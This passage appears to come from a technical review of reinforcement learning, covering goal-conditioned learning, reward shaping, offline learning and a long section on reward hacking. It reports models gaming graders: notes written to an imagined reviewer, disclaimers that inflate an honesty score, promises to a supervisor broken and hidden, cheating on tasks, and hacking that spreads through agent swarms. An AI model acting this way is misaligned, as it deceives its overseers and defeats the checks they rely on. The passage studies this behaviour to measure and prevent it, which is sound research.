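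*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) added a rule that distances in the learned space should match travel times. If the agent took τ steps to reach a goal, the target distance is −τ log γ, so a point just behind a wall can be far away in that space. On seven standard tasks, the method typically matched the best earlier method in less than a third of the training steps. A third successor, *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026), gives the policy the goal's direction and distance in the learned space instead of its raw coordinates. It had a higher success rate than contrastive learning on seven of nine tasks. Success rose from 4.4% to 55.4% on one pushing task but fell from 22.6% to 12.9% on a task in which the ant moves a ball.

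These are mostly toy tasks, but Bohlinger and Peters also tested a detailed simulation of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which is closer to real robotics. They had to bring back much of the hand design. All the methods needed a built-in trotting rhythm to get started, and Bohlinger and Peters added penalties for undesirable ways of moving, expressed as extra travel time. The robot walked to its goals backwards unless a penalty made it walk forwards, but that penalty kept it from climbing boxes more than a few centimetres high, so they removed it for the climbing task. The robot's speed was off by about 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second, compared with 0.07 for PPO with an ordinary hand-written reward and twice as many training steps. In further tests on the Unitree G1, a humanoid, the policies never learned to walk stably.

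### Rewards supplied after training

The falling humanoid is an example of a general problem that Levine acknowledged in the original proposal. Even if an agent can reach every state, there may be no single state that maximises the reward a user has in mind. For example, a user may want a robot to avoid a wet floor on its way, or to go to whichever of two chargers is nearer.

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, offered a more general objective. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected number of future visits to state s′ after action a, with later visits discounted. For a reward that depends only on the state, the value of an action is

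Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

Suppose one action leads to 3 discounted visits to the kitchen and 1 to the wet floor, and another leads to 2 and 0. With a reward of 1 for the kitchen and −2 for the wet floor, the first action is worth 1 and the second 2. Once the floor is dry and its reward is 0, the actions are worth 3 and 2. The agent can switch to the first action without any new training, because only the reward has changed.

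The difficulty is that future visits depend on the policy the agent goes on to follow, and the best policy depends on the reward. Touati and Ollivier therefore train a whole family of policies, each identified by a vector z of d numbers, with two networks, F (forward) and B (backward):

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data, and policy z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. When a user supplies a reward, the agent averages r(s′)B(s′) over its stored data and uses the result as z. Putting this into the formula for Q gives F(s, a, z)·z, so policy z always takes the action with the highest estimated Q for the new reward. If the approximation were exact, the policy would be optimal for any reward.

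In mazes, a simulated arm and the game Ms. Pac-Man, one trained model could reach a target while avoiding forbidden places, or go to the nearer of two targets. For the first task, the researchers took the vector B for the target and subtracted a multiple of the vectors for the forbidden places. With few dimensions, the model lost fine detail, and at d = 25 the agent in one maze often stopped right next to its goal. Touati and Ollivier warn that the agent treats any reward unrelated to B as zero and that their method doesn't solve exploration.

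Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, showed that an exact representation for all rewards needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action, which is infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. With fewer dimensions, there are always some rewards for which the error can be arbitrarily large. It is also unclear whether training converges, because F and the policies depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues avoid this circular dependence by learning the future visits of a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improving on that policy once for each new reward. This method is less ambitious, but it performed 24% better on average across ten simulated control domains.

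*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) also used forward-backward learning, along with recordings of human movement, to control a simulated humanoid about as well as methods built for specific tasks. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) then put such a model on a real Unitree G1 robot. Without retraining, the robot can follow a recorded motion, take up a given pose or act on a reward written after training.

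Training still relied on both active data collection and hand-written rewards, though. The model learned from fresh experience from thousands of simulated robots, and the researchers wrote penalties for behaviour that could damage the hardware, such as pushing a joint to its limit. They also rewarded movements that looked like those in 40 human motion recordings. Adapting the model for a real robot, with limited sensors and varied physics, reduced its performance most on new rewards. In simulation, its average return on them was about a quarter lower than that of an idealised version, while its error in following motions was only 2 to 3% higher.

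### Choosing what counts as a goal

An agent that can reach any goal still needs someone to pick one. In Actionable Models, the user supplies an image of the desired result, but an image also fixes details the user may not care about, such as the choice of slot in Singh and colleagues' bookshelf task. A forward-backward model accepts any reward, but the user still has to write or learn one, which is difficult. However, the user can correct a bad reward without retraining the agent.

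Designers also decide which parts of a state matter, and this can determine whether an agent learns at all. In Swaminathan and colleagues' experiments, a formula fixed in advance extracts the goal from the state, such as the robot's position in a maze or the object's position in a pushing task. Touati and Ollivier trained B for Ms. Pac-Man on the player's position alone, so their model could express any reward that depends on that position but none that depends on other things, such as the monsters. ChronoSRL failed on arm tasks where the goal was an object's position. The untrained arm rarely touched the object, so almost every relabelled goal was where the object already lay. Bohlinger and Peters suggest including the gripper's position in the goal, since the gripper starts to move long before the object does.

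If an agent learns directly from camera images, its designer doesn't have to choose coordinates, but every visible detail becomes part of the goal. Levine's proposal therefore replaces a separate reward for every task with a smaller number of design decisions that apply to many tasks. This still saves a lot of work when the tasks are similar, as they are for a robot arm that moves objects around a table.

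### Relabelling in language and robot models

In 2026, several papers applied hindsight relabelling to large models, in addition to training them on tasks that people had chosen. Levine had proposed training a general model mainly by having it reach arbitrary outcomes, but none of these papers did so.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels wrong arithmetic answers as correct answers to other problems. For example, if a model has to calculate 12 × 7 + 5 but subtracts the 5 and gets 79, its working is a correct solution to 12 × 7 − 5. The paper reports faster learning and higher final accuracy. Relabelling suits this kind of mistake better than a slip such as 12 × 7 = 82, which isn't correct working for any problem.

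When a request is made in language, it is usually harder to say what a failed attempt achieved. A robot's sensors may show where a box ended up, but they don't describe in words what the robot did. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies robot models that take instructions in words. It uses a second model, trained on images and text, to identify which instruction the failed attempt satisfied, and restricts that model to a narrow judgement instead of letting it write a free description.

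*AgentHER* (2026) does something similar for language models that carry out tasks with tools. An agent that was asked for a hotel under $100 and found one for $130 has still shown how to find a hotel under $150. The method accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two separate language models both assign high confidence that the attempt achieves it. Because learned models judge whether the goal has been reached, a mistake that both make would enter the training data as a success.

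## Whether a written reward holds up under strong optimisation

An agent can earn a high score under a written reward and still fail at the task. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average about 20% more than human players.

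A small calculation shows why no amount of extra training would have fixed this. Suppose finishing pays 10 once and ends the episode, while circling hits a target worth 1 every five steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, circling forever is worth

1 + 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 20.4

Even a boat just short of the finishing line would earn more reward by turning round and circling. Circling is the optimal policy for this reward, so a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner. The designer could raise the prize above 20.4, or lower γ below about 0.979, which would make circling worth less than 10. Either change works only for this loop, and another part of the course might contain one that earns more.

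### Bonuses that cannot create a loop

Designers often add points for intermediate steps, a practice called *reward shaping*, because an agent that acts at random may never reach the end of a task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe to add. In one of their examples of an unsafe bonus, designers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in small circles.

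Ng, Harada and Russell give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might measure how far along the course it is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an endless episode, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same holds for an episode that ends, provided the final state has a potential of zero. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking alone.

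Suppose the potential is the number of the last buoy the boat has reached. Moving from buoy 2 to buoy 3 earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97, and moving back earns 0.99 × 2 − 3 = −1.02. With the second move discounted by one step, the round trip earns about −0.04. Waiting at buoy 2 for two steps earns the same, so the boat gains nothing by going back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a bonus on moves does not have this form, adding it changes the best policy in some task.

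Potential-based shaping would not have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from circling, because the points for targets were the underlying reward. Shaping does not change which policy is optimal under that reward, even when the reward is mistaken. In the calculation above, adding the bonus lowers the values of finishing and circling by the same Φ(s₀), so circling is still worth 10.4 more.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

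The reward used in training is usually a *proxy* for what the designers want. A proxy may be wrong in its details and still do no harm. Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues studied when this is the case in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy *hackable* if some switch from one policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

Their main theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. Unless the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same return, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

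The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

where d(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Each reward therefore defines a direction in which to change these frequencies for the fastest gain. If the true reward and the proxy point in different directions, some small change gains on the proxy and loses on the true reward, just as a walker on a hillside can head slightly east and slightly downhill at once.

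For example, suppose the true reward is 2 for each minute spent cleaning the kitchen and 1 for each minute spent cleaning the hall, but the proxy gives 1 for both. The hall is closer to the robot's charger, so the robot can clean the hall for 1.5 minutes for every minute it gives up in the kitchen. Each such swap raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.5. Now suppose the robot could only do nothing, clean the kitchen for ten minutes, or clean the kitchen for ten minutes and then the hall for five. The proxy returns would be 0, 10 and 15, and the true returns 0, 20 and 25. The proxy would be harmless because both returns rank the options in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there are also unhackable proxies that overlook some differences in true return without reversing any.

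The theorem shows only that a harmful exchange exists. The exchange may be tiny, or so hard to find that training never reaches it. Bowling and colleagues' result on the reward hypothesis guarantees that a correct reward exists for preferences that meet certain conditions, but it guarantees nothing about a reward that is only close to correct. How much harm such a reward does depends on how thoroughly the agent searches for higher-scoring policies.

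### Sudden failures in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested what happens when more capable agents optimise flawed rewards. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward across four simulated problems: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, managing blood glucose and playing an Atari game. They then made the agents more capable through larger networks, longer training, finer control over actions or more accurate observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

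In one traffic problem, the policy controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. It is rewarded for average speed, a proxy for the true aim of shortening journeys. Policies with small networks let the cars merge. Above a certain network size, the policy parked a car on the ramp and blocked everyone behind it, which kept the motorway clear. Suppose there are ten cars on the motorway and two on the ramp. If all twelve merge and drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If the ramp is blocked, ten cars drive at 30 and two stand still, so the average rises to 25 even though the two cars on the ramp never complete their journeys.

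Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt call such abrupt changes *phase transitions*. Tests on weaker agents may give designers no warning of them. The over-optimisation curves for learned rewards, in contrast, were smooth enough to fit with simple formulas. However, Pan and colleagues deliberately chose proxies with known flaws and did not correct them when the agents started to exploit them. Commercial developers can watch for hacks during training and repair the reward.

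### Environment review at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began building tools to monitor reward hacking, starting with its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model, where it had noticed the problem only late in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during a training run.

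In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had learned to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code in environments whose instructions mentioned a reviewer, and had started doing so in tasks that didn't mention one. It also added more and more disclaimers, which kept raising its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from an earlier version of the model that had not learned these habits.

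By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, because people had to rule on every environment that the automated review flagged. In April, it therefore stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and the review process, wrote a specification that rewards and environments must meet, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It later found that human reviewers had mistaken some valid warnings for false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer.

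The 10% figure covers broken tasks and configuration errors as well as hackable rewards, so the share that a model could exploit was smaller. Even so, written rewards need maintenance to stay reliable. But the engineers could trace an unwanted behaviour to particular environments and change them, as supporters of written rewards would expect.

### Models that act on what the grader wants

A model that writes to an imaginary reviewer may have learned something about graders in general, not just a trick that works in one environment. Researchers call a model *reward-seeking* if it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. The boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model that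 could fake a test result, but holds back because a grader would probably catch it, is seeking reward without hacking.

A reward-seeking model behaves just like one that is trying to do the task, as long as the grader rewards what the designers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and users who prefer ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models may then suspect a test and change their behaviour.

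The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. Their accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − rate(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

where f is a feature such as list comprehensions and each rate is how often the copy's programs have that feature. If one copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the other 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the users has a negative gap.

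Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against developers, or either against an invented EU regulation, so the model had not just become more responsive to every authority.

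Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which then turned out to be necessary for its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

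The late version already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. The large difference therefore comes mostly from the other copy, which became honest once it believed that honesty would earn a reward. This is worrying because such a model could pass an honesty test and behave differently when it expects no one to grade it. Training against its lapses might only teach it more about what graders check.

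The team also tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three models, each to please one particular party, and the method identified the right party every time on short programming tasks. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards, and its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, but Redwood had judged that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

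These checks make the measurement credible, but the trend comes from a single training run, and its strength varied between evaluations. At the early stage, both sets of invented documents also had the side effect of making the model break fewer promises than before, perhaps because all the documents mentioned honesty.

An independent study, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the same trend. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its training on checkable rewards. The study covers one model and was done during a training course, but it counts against Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

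The models may differ because of their training. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, while a trick that works in one is useless in most others. If that is right, Olmo 3 may have trained on too narrow a range of tasks for reward-seeking to develop. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* does report that a later version, which differed only in having about three more weeks of training on checkable rewards, mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. But a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour to please the grader.

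### One false pass in eight

Graders often make mistakes, and many training runs succeed anyway. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) summarises conflicting research on whether these mistakes harm training. In one study, making up to 20% of verdicts wrong left the final score within a point of the score reached with accurate verdicts. Another compared test suites with and without gaps, and suggested that the trained model's wrong programs were ones its base model already wrote. But other researchers have found that training amplifies a small amount of reward hacking in the base model, and that systematic errors can delay learning, stall it or make it collapse.

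Plesner and colleagues provide more evidence that training can tolerate errors in the reward. Training with a cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge they tried, averaged over their medical, legal and financial questions. They did not examine which kinds of error do damage, and differences in the kinds of error may explain why the studies disagree.

To see the difference, suppose the grader in the earlier GRPO example, where two of eight attempts were right, also accepts one of the six wrong ones. Three attempts pass, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each failure gets about −0.77.

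| Situation | Right answer | Wrong answer, accepted | Wrong answer, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, no grading error | +1.73 | none | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong answer accepted | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong answers accepted | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

In this one update, the model learns to repeat the accepted wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. But if the error is random, the grader will accept some other wrong answer next time. The six wrong answers together get 1.29 − 5 × 0.77, or about −2.58, which is an average of −0.43. Over many groups, each kind of wrong answer so becomes less likely and the right answer more likely, though more slowly than with a perfect grader.

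The same holds for larger error rates. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and its errors don't depend on what the answers contain. The expected rewards are then 0.9 and 0.2, so the reward for right answers is still 0.7 higher on average, compared with 1 under a perfect grader. As long as this difference is positive, random errors change the speed of learning but not its direction. One of the theoretical studies that Li, Pandey and Chen cite reaches the same conclusion.

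If the grader always accepts the same trick, the trick gets +1.29 every time the model tries it, so it becomes more common. Once four of the eight attempts use it, honest attempts that fail get −1.73 (last row of the table), which strongly discourages the model from making them. Learning stops when all eight attempts pass, leaving a model that scores perfectly but still uses the trick.

Some of the evidence that training tolerates poor graders may come from a peculiarity of the models tested. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that Qwen 2.5 Math 7B gained 24.6 points on a mathematics benchmark when trained with correct rewards, 21.2 when only wrong answers earned a reward, and 15.8 with random rewards. Popular models from other families did not improve in this way. When a Qwen model does well with a poor grader, the grader's correct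 judgements may therefore have contributed little. Plesner and colleagues also trained only Qwen models, but theirs were from a newer generation, and the weakest judges did harm some of them.

### Errors that many tasks share

Li, Pandey and Chen tested whether repeated errors do more damage, using a problem small enough to calculate exactly. They trained a network with about 100,000 weights on the 64 multiplication questions that pair two whole numbers from 2 to 9. For each question, the grader accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer, so the number of grading errors was always the same. They varied only how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer.

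In theory, training might only filter out what the grader rejects. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where ρ is the base model, x the question and y the answer. Two answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the base model. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the accepted wrong answer 10% of the time. As β approaches zero, those become 75% and 25%. The grader then awards full marks to a model that is wrong a quarter of the time, but the ratio of accepted errors to right answers is no worse than before training.

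The results depended on how many questions shared the same grading error. With GRPO, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong at the start. This share fell by about 10 percentage points when the grader accepted each wrong answer for only one question, and rose by about 66 points when it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64. Because the same weights answer every question, accepting "17" for one question and rejecting it for the other 63 means that most updates make the network less likely to write 17 anywhere. When the grader accepts 17 for all 64, there are no rejections to counteract the reward.

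Li and colleagues compared two corrections to a grader that removed the same number of errors. Removing the one shared error left the network up to 38 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, although the gap was only 8 points at a lower learning rate. A KL penalty did not substitute for fixing the grader. When errors were scattered, a strong penalty cut accuracy from 98% to 82% because it kept the network close to the base model's mistakes.

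Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that, in a language model, a gap in the tests for one program resembles a scattered error, while a way of tampering with tests that works in every environment resembles a shared one. This is their hypothesis about the conflicting studies, and they have not measured it in a real language model. The network in their experiment also learned its wrong answers from examples planted in its first stage of training, so the experiment doesn't show how a model discovers a trick.

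Some systematic errors are impossible to remove because no test can confirm the answer. Tests can show that a program has a bug, but passing them doesn't prove that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a reward that pays b when a model declares a program correct and r when it declares the program faulty and supplies an input that makes it fail. If the program has a bug that the tests miss, declaring it correct always pays b. Looking for the bug pays r only if the model succeeds, which it does with probability p. The honest attempt is the better bet if

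p · r > b

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's coding models found a working input 73.5% of the time before reinforcement learning, so its success rate p was 0.735. If the reward for a working input (r) and the reward for a bluff (b) are both 1, an honest attempt earns 0.735 on average and a bluff earns 1. For honest attempts to earn more, r has to be above about 1.36. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule with small models on logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics. When p · r/b was above 1 at the start, no run ended with the model bluffing almost every time. Too high a reward for finding bugs caused the opposite mistake. At a ratio of 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs faulty.

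Runs that started with a ratio slightly below 1 could still end with mostly honest verdicts, because practice made the honest attempts more successful. On the easier puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs first moved towards bluffing and then recovered, giving the honest verdict in 68 to 85% of the cases where a bluff was possible. Four comparison runs gave honest verdicts the same average reward at the start, but assigned it at random, regardless of whether the supporting work was right, and all four collapsed into bluffing. A designer can therefore make a reward with a known gap work, but has to measure the model's success rate and set the rewards to suit it.

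### How often recent models cheat

Figures from December 2026 suggest that stronger optimisation does not always lead to more hacking, since the newest models are not consistently the worst offenders. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging the results over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives results for more of the models and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

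| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | InternetUA |
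| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | InternetUA |

Some of the most capable models cheat the least, so stronger models don't necessarily hack often. But we can't tell from these figures whether the written rewards held up, because Gray Swan tests only finished models, and developers can find hacks during training, repair environments and train models separately to behave well before then. A reward-seeking model might also do well in such a test because it expects somebody to check.

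Other tests are less reassuring. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. These results are compatible with Gray Swan's, because a model that cheats in only 1% of runs still counts as having cheated.

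A model's low rate of cheating when it works alone may also be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did so when the teammate's work had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to new problems with no teammates' work to copy. On these, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none.

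### Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test would repeat Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's experiment with a large language model. Researchers would train the model for increasingly long periods on realistic environments and also grade its work with a stricter method that never affects the reward. If the written reward kept rising while the stricter grade fell, the reward would have failed under optimisation. Running the experiment with and without repairs to the environments would show how much those repairs contribute to the low cheating rate in finished models.

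The second grade needs to be trustworthy, but both human inspectors and AI judges miss hacks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) avoids this problem by building loopholes into programming tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This measures hacking reliably for the planted loopholes, but a model may find others. Efroni also tests whether instructions can prevent exploits that they do not describe.

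To find out which grading errors matter, researchers could measure, for a real language model and its grader, how many tasks share each wrong answer the grader accepts. If Li, Pandey and Chen's account is right, training will amplify the widely shared errors and suppress most of the others. If training did not do this, the conflicting studies would need another explanation.

The useful experiment on reward-seeking would vary the range of training tasks, keep the amount of training fixed, and measure the grader gap at regular intervals. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to calculate how much different training pressures contribute to a trait becoming more common. If the gap grew with the variety of tasks, the results on o3 and Olmo 3 would be consistent with each other. Developers of general models would then face a trade-off, because the variety they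 want for generalisation would also widen the gap.

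## Whether a robot or game-playing agent can learn from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning needs fresh experience as well as a reward that holds up under optimisation. For a robot, gathering that experience takes time, causes wear and requires human supervision. Offline learning would remove this need by training the policy on a static dataset. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot whose recordings include one soup made with onions and meat and another made with carrots and cucumbers. The robot might learn from these to make a soup with onions and carrots without new practice.

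To do better than the behaviour recorded in its dataset, a robot has to estimate what would have happened if it had acted differently. When it changes its behaviour, it also changes the situations it gets into and the actions it has to evaluate, and these can differ from those in the dataset. Researchers call this mismatch *distribution shift*. It is less of a problem for a network that labels photographs, because new photographs usually resemble the ones the network trained on.

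### An overrated action that nobody tried

Many methods for games and robots learn Q(s, a), the expected return of an action. Each recorded step supplies a state, an action, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum covers every action a′ available in s′, including actions that nobody took there. This is *temporal-difference learning*. Using the network's own estimate as part of its target is called *bootstrapping*.

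Suppose every recorded action in state B is worth 1.0. Another action, missing from the dataset, is worth 0.2, but the network estimates its value at 1.4. The agent values a state by its highest action estimate, so B appears to be worth 1.4. With γ at 0.9 and no reward on the way, moving to B from an earlier state A appears to be worth 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, although its true value is at most 0.9. If A also offers a recorded action worth 1.1, the agent rejects it, moves to B, takes the unrecorded action and ends up with 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

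An agent that could act would try the action, receive about 0.2 and lower its estimate. After a few attempts it would return to the actions worth 1.0. An offline learner has no data that contradicts the guess, so the error stays and spreads to the value estimates of every state that leads to B.

Such errors occur even when the network's guesses are right on average. If ten untried actions are each worth 0.5, and the guesses have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest guess averages about 1.27, which is more than the value of a recorded action worth 1.0. Underestimates do less damage, because an agent that underrates an untried action keeps choosing recorded actions.

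### Two learners and one stream of experience

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of young animals so that both had the same visual experience but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed normal vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes a similar experiment with Atari games. An active agent played and learned as usual. A passive agent with the same kind of network trained on the same batches of data in the same order, but never chose actions during training.

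The passive agent generally did far worse. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents rated different actions as best in more than 75% of situations, on average across 57 games. In about 12 games, the passive network also strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and these errors grew during training.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether bootstrapping caused the passive agent's poor performance by giving it the active agent's targets, so that both networks learned from identical inputs and targets. The passive network stopped overestimating values relative to the active one, but it still failed to play well in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore made the problem worse but was not its main cause.

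In another version of the experiment, the researchers copied a network that already played well, froze the original, and trained the copy on data from the original's play. The copy's performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. The same happened when the copy was trained only to predict the returns that the frozen player went on to earn, a purely supervised task with no bootstrapping. It predicted the returns of common actions well but misjudged rare ones, and overrating a few of them was enough to ruin its play.

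The passive agent did relatively better when the active agent chose more of its actions at random, because the data then included the results of more alternatives. A larger store of past play also helped, though mainly by delaying the decline. Training the passive agent more often on the same data made it perform worse.

Training the passive agent on some of its own experience helped most. When 10 to 20% of its training data came from its own play, the gap narrowed substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset without some additional constraint.

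Ostrovski and colleagues trained their agents with ordinary Q-learning, without the corrections that researchers had designed for offline data. By default, they stored only the latest million steps of data. They contrast their results with earlier work in which agents learned Atari games well offline from a full training history of 200 million steps. The experiment shows that data good enough for the agent that collected it may not be good enough for another agent. It leaves open how far better algorithms and broader data can close the gap.

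### Lower values for untried actions

One correction is to make the learner pessimistic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = α E[log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

Here a is the recorded action, and the sum runs over all possible actions a′. The first term lowers high estimates and raises the estimates for recorded actions, and α sets its strength. The second term is the ordinary error against the target y.

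For example, suppose two actions appear equally often in the data, each with an estimate of 1.0, and an untried action has an estimate of 1.4. The penalty pushes an action's estimate down by α times the difference between its share of Σ exp Q and its share of the data. This difference is 0.43 − 0 for the untried action, so its estimate falls. It is 0.29 − 0.50, or about −0.21, for each recorded action, so their estimates rise. The ordinary error term pulls the recorded actions' estimates back towards 1.0, but it doesn't apply to the untried action, whose estimate keeps falling until the maximum no longer picks it.

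Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the learner will, with high probability, not overestimate the average value of its policy's actions, though it may still overestimate individual ones. The required α shrinks as the amount of data grows. The basic proof assumes that every action appears at least occasionally in each recorded state, so it does not fully cover actions that were never tried. In experiments, the method often achieved 2 to 5 times the return of earlier offline methods. On several datasets of human behaviour, it was the only method tested that beat plain imitation.

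Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoided the guess altogether. Their method never asks for the value of an action outside the dataset. It trains a state value V(s) to approach the value of the best *recorded* action, by minimising

E[w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²]

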